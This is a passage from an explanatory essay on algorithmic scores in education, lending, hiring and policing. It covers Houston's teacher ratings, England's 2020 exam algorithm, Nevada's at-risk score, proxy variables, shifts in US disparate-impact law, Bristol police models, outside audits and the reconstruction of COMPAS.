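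The teachers also alleged that Houston made supervisors align their classroom observation ratings with EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found the evidence disputed. Under such a policy, agreement between the ratings and the scores would not be evidence that either was valid.

The case ended before trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

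By 2019, ten states and Washington, D.C. had also stopped requiring teacher evaluations to include some measure of pupils' growth, while 34 states still required one, according to Education Week (2019). A later count by NCTQ, a research and advocacy group that favours such measures, implies that 29 states require one. Not all of these measures are value-added ratings. Eight of the 34 states let districts use portfolios or their own assessments instead of state test data. According to the PRiME Center's *Student Growth Models*, nearly half of the states mainly use growth percentiles, which rank a pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar past scores. Switching to percentiles does not avoid the problems of noise and sorting, since the American Statistical Association considers the statistical issues similar. Some states use growth models to judge schools or find struggling pupils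 instead of rating teachers.

### England's exam grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Pupils in England still needed A-level grades, which decide university places. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, sets out the aim of giving each pupil the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. Nobody could check those predictions against real results, because the exams were never held.

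Teachers sent in two judgements for every pupil in each subject: a predicted grade and a place in a ranking of the class, without ties. For most classes, the algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grade. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Adjust that distribution if this year's class had stronger or weaker earlier exam results than past classes.
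3. Share out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

The full rules, in Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), also gave every pupil an estimated mark and reset the grade boundaries for each subject.

Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and nobody got the top grade, A*. This year it has 20 pupils whose earlier results are similar to those of past pupils. Before any change to the grade boundaries, the algorithm awards two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The best pupil gets an A rather than an A*, even if she is the strongest chemist the school has ever had, because one pupil's earlier results barely shift the class average. The four lowest-ranked pupils get Ds even if their teacher thinks they would all have earned Cs. The pupils ranked eighth and ninth get a B and a C, even if their teacher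 couldn't tell which was better.

Ofqual (2020) decided after a public consultation to give a school's record more weight than its teachers' grades, so that pupils would not gain or lose from having a generous or severe teacher. It also left out trends in a school's results. In a guide for schools, Ofqual (2020) explained that most schools' results move up and down too irregularly for a model to predict a trend. That is a reasonable statistical argument, but leaving out trends disadvantaged pupils at schools that really were improving.

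Small classes had too little history for the method to work. In classes of about five pupils or fewer, the teachers' predicted grades stood, and in classes of between about five and fifteen, the algorithm combined those predictions with its own grades. This exemption helped pupils in small classes because teachers had been optimistic. The algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' grades in the results pupils received on August 13. Small classes were more common at private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives. The algorithm also lowered grades somewhat more often for poorer pupils. Compared with teachers' predictions, it cut the share of pupils awarded a C or better by about 10 percentage points in the poorest group and about 8 in the richest.

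After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on August 17. Pupils received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. About 38% of A-level grades were then an A or A*, up from about a quarter in 2019, so teachers' predictions were also a poor measure of what exams would have given. The algorithm came much closer to the usual national distribution, but matching the distribution for the country, or even for each school, does not show that the right pupils got the right grades.

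### Nevada's count of pupils at risk

Nevada gives school districts extra money for pupils it considers at risk. Until 2023 it identified them by family income. It then switched to a "grad score", which the software company Infinite Campus calculates for each pupil. According to The Nevada Independent, the score runs from 50 to 150 and draws on 75 factors, and a lower number means a lower chance of graduating. Pupils at or below the 20th percentile, a score of 72, qualified. Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show what happened:

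| School year | Measure | Pupils funded as at risk | Total funding | Funding per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Family income | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | Grad score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | Grad score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

The number of funded pupils fell by 77%, while total funding almost tripled. Funding for Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, rose from $51.8 million to $165.3 million in the first year. Funding fell sharply at some schools. Mater Academy of Northern Nevada, a charter school, had 258 funded pupils under the old measure and 4 under the new one, and its funding fell from about $62,000 to $12,600.

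The fall in the count does not mean that need fell. State law now defines at-risk pupils as the 20% in greatest need, so their share would stay the same even if every child in Nevada improved or got worse. The score flagged 97,395 pupils in 2023–24, but about 34,000 of them brought in no at-risk funding because they already brought in funding as English learners or special education pupils. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, testified that the company had promoted the score partly by saying that customers could set the cut-off to match the number of pupils they wanted to serve.

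The target trait also differs from the recorded outcome. The law refers to pupils who need additional services to graduate, while the score predicts whether they will graduate on time. A poor child who gets good grades because of free tutoring may need the tutoring to continue, but her score will indicate that she is likely to graduate on time. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* objects that pupils who improve with extra help lose the funding that paid for it.

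*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a review published by the Nevada education department, compared the score with other signs of need. Of the pupils the score flagged, 74% qualified automatically for free or cheaper school meals because their families received certain benefits, compared with 42% of all pupils. In English, 60% of flagged pupils scored at the lowest level, compared with 26% of pupils who were not flagged. The score flagged 46% of Black pupils and 9% of White pupils, although in this case a flag brings the school money.

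These comparisons are limited evidence that the score predicts graduation. Its inputs include academic performance and economic stability, so it would agree with test results and family poverty to some extent even if it predicted graduation badly. A stronger test would follow flagged and unflagged pupils to see who graduates, as researchers have done with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Tanner and colleagues did not run that test, and they explicitly assume the score is accurate when they argue that it targets money more precisely than broad categories do.

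They did examine the score's stability. Of the pupils funded in the first year, 27% lost their status by the next because their scores had changed. If the state had used automatic qualification for school meals instead, 12% would have lost their status because they no longer qualified. Some of this turnover may reflect real improvement, so it does not prove that the score is unreliable. A fairer test of reliability would compare scores taken a few weeks apart, when few pupils' prospects have changed. Education Week (2024) reported that the score can change daily, but Nevada counts its at-risk pupils on a single date, October 1. Whatever its cause, the turnover makes budgeting harder for districts such as Washoe County, which lost 36% of its funded pupils in a year.

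The Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* describes how a Nevada lawmaker challenged the secrecy of the formula in January 2025. A law passed that year required a review of how the state defines at-risk pupils. In August, outside experts advised the state board's subcommittee against relying too heavily on opaque algorithms, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The subcommittee then studied replacements such as family benefits, homelessness, foster care and test performance. Minutes from the Nevada Department of Education (2025) show that by October the versions under study identified even fewer pupils than the grad score did. In April 2026 the school funding commission's working group was still waiting for data on what the at-risk money had achieved before recommending any change, according to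 the Nevada Department of Education's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The commission planned a final report for November.

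## Checking the inputs for stand-ins for race, sex, age and poverty

A score that predicts the right outcome can still disadvantage a protected group through its inputs. Organisations usually try to prevent this by deleting race and sex from the data, but the remaining inputs often carry the same information.

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 80% live in area 1 and 20% in area 2. In group B, the shares are reversed. A lender that approves everyone in area 2 and nobody in area 1 will accept 100 people from group A (20%) and 400 from group B (80%), although nobody told the lender which group each applicant belonged to.

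Deleting the area may not help much either. If the lender also knows which bank branch each applicant used or which high school they attended, a program can largely reconstruct the area from that.

Inputs can stand in for poverty in the same way. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied about 250,000 purchases on credit at a German online furniture shop. Customers with Android phones defaulted more often than those with iPhones, and the gap was as large as the one between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. iPhone owners tend to be richer, so a phone's operating system can indicate wealth even though it doesn't cause anyone to miss a payment. US credit law protects people who receive public assistance, but not people with low incomes as such, so a lender could penalise poorer applicants through an input like this without breaking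 a federal rule.

Amazon found stand-ins for sex in a recruiting tool it never managed to fix. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that a team began building the tool in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The tool was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool was not gender-neutral in rating applicants for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

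Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms but could not be sure it wouldn't use others like them. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

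### Measuring what each input contributes

The lender can start by using its inputs to predict which group each applicant belongs to. In the example, guessing "group A" for everyone in area 1 and "group B" for everyone in area 2 is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, while random guessing would be right for about 500. The test should use all the inputs together, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. When one group is small, high accuracy alone doesn't show that the inputs reveal group membership, because always guessing the larger group would also be right for most applicants.

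Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, because US rules generally forbid them to ask except on mortgage applications. Testers therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

A high accuracy in this test shows that the inputs could reveal the group. It doesn't show that the score makes use of that. To find out, the lender can rebuild the model without each input in turn. Suppose it has three inputs, and each version of the model approves the 500 applicants it rates safest:

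| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Defaults among 500 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 36% | 64% | 28 points | 40 |
| Without area | 45% | 55% | 10 points | 42 |
| Without debt | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 52 |
| Without missed payments | 28% | 72% | 44 points | 70 |
| Rent record in place of area | 47% | 53% | 6 points | 40 |

Area adds 18 points to the gap and prevents two defaults. At the $300 gain and $700 loss per loan used earlier, each extra default costs $1,000, so dropping area would reduce the lender's profit from $110,000 to $108,000. A difference of two defaults could easily be chance, so the lender should repeat the comparison on other samples before concluding that area is worth even $2,000. Debt is easier to justify, since it adds only 4 points to the gap and prevents 12 defaults. Dropping missed payments would widen the gap and increase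 defaults, because the model would then rely more on area.

Another test shows how much of an input's predictive value comes from its link to group membership. The lender refits the model with group membership included and checks how the other weights change. If the weight on area falls almost to zero, area was mostly standing in for the group. If it hardly changes, area also predicts default among people of the same group. The Federal Reserve Board's test of account age used the same principle. A lender can run this test without using anyone's group in real decisions.

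The last row of the table is a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Designers can look for one by swapping inputs, changing how the program weighs different errors, or instructing it to minimise the gap and the errors together. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that such models will often exist, because many models can predict an outcome equally well while treating groups differently. They conclude that companies should have a duty to search for these alternatives.

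If a lender tries 1,000 models on the same applicants, some will have a small gap between groups by luck, and the gap may return with new applicants. The lender should therefore check the chosen model on data not used in the search. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) shows that purely numerical definitions of a better alternative have problems without such data. It proposes judging whether a company's search was reasonable, since no company can try every possible model.

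### Where a borrower went to college

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses education as an input to its loan model. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in their college. For a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

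Upstart objected that a few invented applicants could not show how the model treated real ones. It could also cite results published in 2019 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The improvements extended to every racial and ethnic group tested.

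Both sets of figures could be right. A new model can help every group compared with an old one and still charge Howard graduates more than equally reliable graduates of other colleges. The test quotes showed that college affected the price, but not whether the difference was justified. That would depend on whether otherwise similar graduates of the two universities repaid at different rates.

Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, review its model. The reviewers found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than White applicants. They identified an alternative with a smaller gap, but Upstart considered the loss of accuracy too great. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to narrow the gap.

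In July 2025, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans soon after repayment begins. An applicant with a perfect payment record could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. According to the office, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms.

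The office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects, had trained them on its staff's discretionary decisions, and had automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. Earnest agreed to set up regular testing and to report to the state. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations, and the published terms do not show how much the default rate had widened the gap.

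### When a more accurate model widens the gap

Some disparities remain even when no input stands in for race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to compare a traditional formula with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The random forest predicted default more accurately. It gave roughly 65% of White and Asian borrowers a lower predicted risk of default than the formula did, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

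The researchers then estimated that if lenders switched, slightly more people would get loans and the gap in approvals between groups would narrow a little. But interest rates would differ more between groups. They would also vary more within each group, and this increase in variation would be about twice as large among Black and Hispanic borrowers as among White borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the random forest's ability to fit curved relationships, rather than to the model inferring borrowers' race from the other inputs. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers earn $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000, and their true default risks are 12%, 4% and 2%. A straight-line formula would estimate 11%, 6% and 1%. A flexible model would get all three right, which raises the estimate for the lowest earners and lowers it for those in the middle. If more of group A are low earners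 and more of group B are in the middle, the gap between the groups grows, even though the model has not inferred anyone's group.

Removing stand-ins for race would not reverse such a change. The lender would have to decide whether the more accurate estimates justified the wider gap, or look for another model.

### When removing an input backfires

The row without missed payments in the lender's table illustrates a common objection to deleting inputs. If an input helps identify reliable members of a disadvantaged group, deleting it can hurt them.

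About a dozen American states have restricted employer credit checks, partly because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson (2016), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimated that these bans reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 7% to 16%. They attribute this to employers relying more on their beliefs about groups when they have less information about individuals.

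Suppose an employer wants workers who are at least 60% likely to stay for a year. In group A, 70% stay that long, compared with 50% in group B. Half of group B have clean credit records, and 70% of that half stay, compared with 30% of the rest. With credit checks, the employer would hire the half of group B with clean records. Without credit checks, an employer willing to break the law by judging people on their group's average would hire nobody from group B.

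Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *No More Credit Score*, found that bans on employer credit checks increased employment in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers began asking for more education and experience, and on balance Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found that the bans helped job seekers in financial difficulty find work. A ban can therefore help people with bad credit while hurting some of the Black workers legislators meant to help.

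These studies describe human employers, who can usually guess an applicant's race from a name or an interview. An algorithm that never receives race can't use a group average so directly, but it can give more weight to the remaining stand-ins. Anyone who deletes an input should therefore retrain the model and measure the gap again.

### What US law requires

American law has dealt with these questions mainly through disparate impact, the theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court adopted the theory for employment in 1971. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, it ruled against a company that had required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination,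 in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Regulators applied similar steps to lending and housing. The lender in the table could perhaps justify using area at the second step, but it would lose at the third if it refused to use rent records instead.

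In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate impact. As HUD (2026), the federal housing department, quotes it, the order set a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can change what agencies enforce, but it can't repeal a statute. The position now differs by type of decision:

| Decision | What federal agencies have done | Where a claim can still rest |
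|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Dropped most enforcement and proposed a much narrower test | Title VII, state law |
| Mortgages and home-equity loans | Proposed removing the housing regulations on disparate impact | Fair Housing Act, state law |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal and student loans | Removed disparate impact from the credit regulations | State law, or federal credit law if a court rejects the agency's reading |
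| Schools that receive federal money | Removed disparate impact from civil rights regulations | State law |

The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability for recipients of federal money, including schools, in December 2025 (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The Education Department dropped its own rule the following July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A federal complaint about a score like Nevada's would now need evidence of intent to discriminate.

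#### Lending and housing

The CFPB's new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which took effect on July 21, 2026, reverses a position that regulators had held since 1977. Using a stand-in for race or sex still counts as discrimination, but only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by race or sex. A lender that used cohort default rates purely because they predicted default would lack that intention, whatever the effect on Black applicants. Lenders must still give people reasons for refusing them credit.

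The Bureau's argument rests on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the Bureau finds nothing about effects in those words and thinks earlier regulators relied too heavily on reports from Congress. The Bureau also fears that the old standard pushed lenders to balance their decisions by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

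The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It says Congress passed the credit law with *Griggs* in mind, and that Senate and House reports at the time referred to the effects test. Congress later amended the law several times without objecting to fifty years of consistent interpretation. The group also relies on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that disparate impact claims are available where a law's text refers to the consequences of actions and such claims fit the law's purpose.

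The National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the rule, but that ruling helps its case less than the group suggests. The employment and housing laws contain phrases about depriving people of opportunities or making housing unavailable, and the credit law has no obvious equivalent. The credit law's history favours the old interpretation, while its text gives the Bureau a serious argument. Courts will have to decide for themselves, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

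Housing loans have firmer protection. *Inclusive Communities* upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and loans secured on a home. In January 2026 HUD proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. State attorneys general replied that this would create confusion and weaken deterrence, according to Orrick (2026). Repealing the regulations would not overturn the ruling, however. The Act doesn't cover an unsecured personal loan from Upstart or a student loan from Earnest.

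For those loans, state law matters most. Greenberg Traurig points to New York and Illinois, where courts and state agencies have accepted disparate impact claims in lending. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. NFHA (2026), the group suing the CFPB, reported that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

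#### Employment

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to close almost all complaints based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of the employer's likely intent.

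The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case from New Haven, Connecticut. The city threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better than others and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit if it used the scores. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office argues that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and that this puts constant pressure on employers to make decisions by race.

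To relieve that pressure, the Office would make all three steps harder for workers. It would presume that selection methods are related to the job, and count a method as unlawful only if it is irrational or arbitrary. Workers would have to exclude outside factors and prove that the method itself caused the disparity. They would also need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. An employer could then defend an input such as commuting distance, which Evolv dropped, by blaming any racial gap on segregated housing.

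Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a reply that former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published in July. The former leaders note that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that concerns effects. They say the Office relies heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed, and that the majority had already reconciled the law's two kinds of discrimination claim. They also warn that the narrower test would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Burrows, one of the two former chairs, makes a similar point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

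The critics' strongest argument is against the presumption that a practice is job-related. The 1991 law requires the employer to demonstrate that it is, and Congress passed that part to override a Supreme Court decision that had left the burden of persuasion on workers. The presumption would shift much of that burden back to workers. The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court has never fully resolved it.

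The opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue, as applicants are doing over Workday's screening software. But in October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on using criminal records in hiring, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on selection methods.

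States have moved in different directions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, while Texas forbids only AI systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate, according to the National Law Review. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules that cover automated tools, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026). An employer that recruits nationally may have to meet the strictest of these standards whatever the federal government does.

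#### Whether searching for a fairer model is itself lawful

The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that a neutral decision becomes intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, members of group B could sue a company that chose the rent-record model because it narrowed the gap. *Ricci* offers some protection, because the majority wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Comparing models before anyone has applied is therefore safer than replacing one after seeing who it selected.

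A pending Supreme Court case may affect how much leeway companies have. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute in Montgomery County, Maryland, where selective schools began considering poverty at applicants' previous schools. The share of Asian American pupils they admitted then fell. Parents say that was the purpose, but lower courts dismissed their claim because Asian American pupils were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The justices agreed in October to decide whether people who claim that a neutral policy targets them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately.

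The case concerns a public school system, so a ruling would not automatically apply to private companies, though Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that it could have implications for employment. If the parents win, a company's records of its search could help the other side. But if those records show that the rent-record model did not increase defaults, the company would at least have a reason for choosing it that is unrelated to race.

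## Finding out how a score is computed

The lender in the last section could rebuild its own model, leaving out one input at a time, and see what changed. A refused borrower, a defendant or a journalist usually can't, and sometimes the organisation that uses a score can't either. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and models too complex for anyone to follow. In practice, a score can also be opaque because nobody kept the records.

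| Why people can't tell how a score works | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps the method secret | SAS withheld its equations from Houston's school district | Disclosure, or access for an auditor bound to confidentiality |
| The reader lacks technical knowledge | Dana gets the lender's formula but doesn't know what *e* means | A plain explanation using her own figures |
| The model is too complex | Thousands of inputs affect one another's weight | A simpler model, or tests of how the model behaves |
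| Nobody kept the records | Reviewers in Bristol could not find the source code | Archiving the code, inputs and test results, and withdrawing a score that lacks them |

The wrong remedy for opacity may achieve nothing. For example, publishing the code of a model with thousands of inputs would end the secrecy, but most readers still would not understand how the model computes a score.

### The missing records in Bristol

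In 2016 Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. Their joint team used it to score children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. The police built other models to predict burglary, domestic abuse and missed court dates. Wilding and Burgess counted at least 23 models in their 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*.

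The sexual-exploitation model searched for children who resembled 1,000 known victims in anonymised data from the charity Barnardo's. At first it mostly flagged children whom social workers already knew. The police then wanted it to cover five council areas, but they could not agree data sharing with the other councils, so they used only police data. Staff noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both exploitation models, which its staff had called "not fit for operational use".

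Social Finance, a non-profit that the council had hired to review the project, wanted to test the models but could not find their source code or variables. Neither the council nor the police appear to have recorded why they dropped the models. The inputs of the criminal-exploitation model are also uncertain. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* lists rent arrears and free school meals among them, while Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes the score as a sum of risk factors in police data. The two accounts may describe different versions of the model, but nobody can confirm this without records.

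According to Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* page, the force's own staff built all its models, mainly decision trees and regressions. Secrecy and complexity therefore don't explain this case well, since no vendor had a trade secret to protect and these methods are often among the easier ones to follow.

The journalists also obtained more than 36,000 performance figures for 13 of the force's models. Eticas, an auditing firm, found that most of the models had low precision. The burglary model's precision stayed below 10% for more than three years, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would go on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed this model and that an automated process had kept testing an old file. If so, the figure is not evidence of harm to the public. Anyone who requests performance data should therefore ask for the base rate and when the organisation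 used each model. If one person in 200 commits a burglary, a group in which 8% do so is 16 times as risky as average, even though the score is wrong about most of its members.

The force does use a model in its Offender Management App. According to Wilding and Burgess, it flags one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend. At those rates, for every 300 people who offend, it would flag 100 of them and about 33 people who do not.

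Public records requests to Avon and Somerset Police have had mixed results. The force's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025) lists all 91 inputs of a model concerned with violent offenders. Each input is a count of the offences police have linked to a person in one of 13 categories and one of seven time windows, such as robberies three to six months ago. The list shows that the model relies entirely on police records, but not how much each count affects the score. The force held no list of the models behind a second app. In July 2025 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025) that the force had broken that law by not answering parts of a request about its Reoffender model.

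Other police forces have started keeping transparency records earlier. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published one for DARAT, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, while the tool was still in development.

### Testing a score from outside

An outsider who can submit cases can send pairs that differ in one input. Suppose a tester learns three of the invented lender's estimates: 38% for Dana, 21% for Dana without her missed payment, and 12% for Martin, who has also missed one payment but whose accounts are ten years older on average. The tester converts each risk *p* back into the lender's *z*:

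z = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives about −0.5, −1.3 and −2.0. The missed payment explains the 0.8 difference between the first two, and ten years of account age explain the 1.5 difference between the first and third, or 0.15 a year. The tester could work out the whole formula from three cases because they knew its form and it had only two inputs. If the effect of a missed payment depended on the applicant's debts, the tester would need to try many combinations.

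Software can now do much of the work of finding out how a score is computed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of age. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to audit each copy three times using only the copy's predictions for invented patients. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script by programmers who knew what kinds of flaw to look for found all 24.

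The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. The prompt had named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an auditor would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

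A tester also has to trust that the company treats test cases like real ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of thousands of small models. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model when measuring the gap in average predictions between two groups. Access to the model's internal calculations mattered most for detecting a company that answered a query with the result for some other input.

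Often an outsider can't submit cases but can get a list of people with their scores. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) use such a list to fit a readable model that predicts the score instead of the outcome. They first tried this on a published formula for judging whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. The formula gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. Using 126,457 scored stops with 40 possible inputs, their model recovered these weights and gave the other inputs zero. In Chicago, the police had released 16 inputs and named the eight that their score used. The fitted model gave weight only to those eight.

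The method is less reliable when the list of inputs leaves out some that the score uses, so Tan and colleagues fit a second model to what people actually did. If both models make their larger errors on the same people, the score probably uses helpful information that the outsider lacks.

The remaining option is to request the developer's own validation data. A useful request covers the definition of the recorded outcome, the dates and population of the test, and the four counts in the lender's error table, broken down by group. If the organisation refuses, the people it scores may be able to request their own records and pool them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) applies this approach to Uber's pay.

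### Reconstructing COMPAS

The best-known attempts to work out a secret formula concern COMPAS. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), printed a formula for the violence score in a guide for practitioners:

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocation and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

The guide omits the weights. The last three terms are scales that COMPAS computes from answers to a questionnaire.

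Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked the formula against public data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They had none of the 12 answers behind the vocation scale, so they looked only at the lowest score at each age. A defendant with no earlier arrests, and nothing on the other scales, should have the lowest possible score for someone of that age. If the guide were right, these minimum scores would fall in a straight line as age rose. Instead they followed a curve:

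| Age | Estimated fall in the raw violence score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Under 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 34 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.025 |

By this estimate, a year of age counts about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. ProPublica, the news organisation whose analysis started the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS, had assumed that every year counts equally. If one racial group is younger than another, a model with the wrong age effect can attribute to race some of the difference in scores that is due to age. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

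Tan and colleagues used the same newspaper data and found that their fitted model gave Black defendants higher risks than later arrests justified. But their test suggested that the data lacked key inputs, so race in their model may have stood in for missing answers about work or drug use. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without those answers.

Northpointe replied that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" and was not a technical document. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that practitioners and reporters could easily take an equation literally. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still presents the violence score as a simple weighted sum.

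In the researchers' reconstruction, the general score barely seemed to depend on criminal history. Northpointe also pointed out in its reply that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer, so their surprising result probably came partly from using the wrong input.

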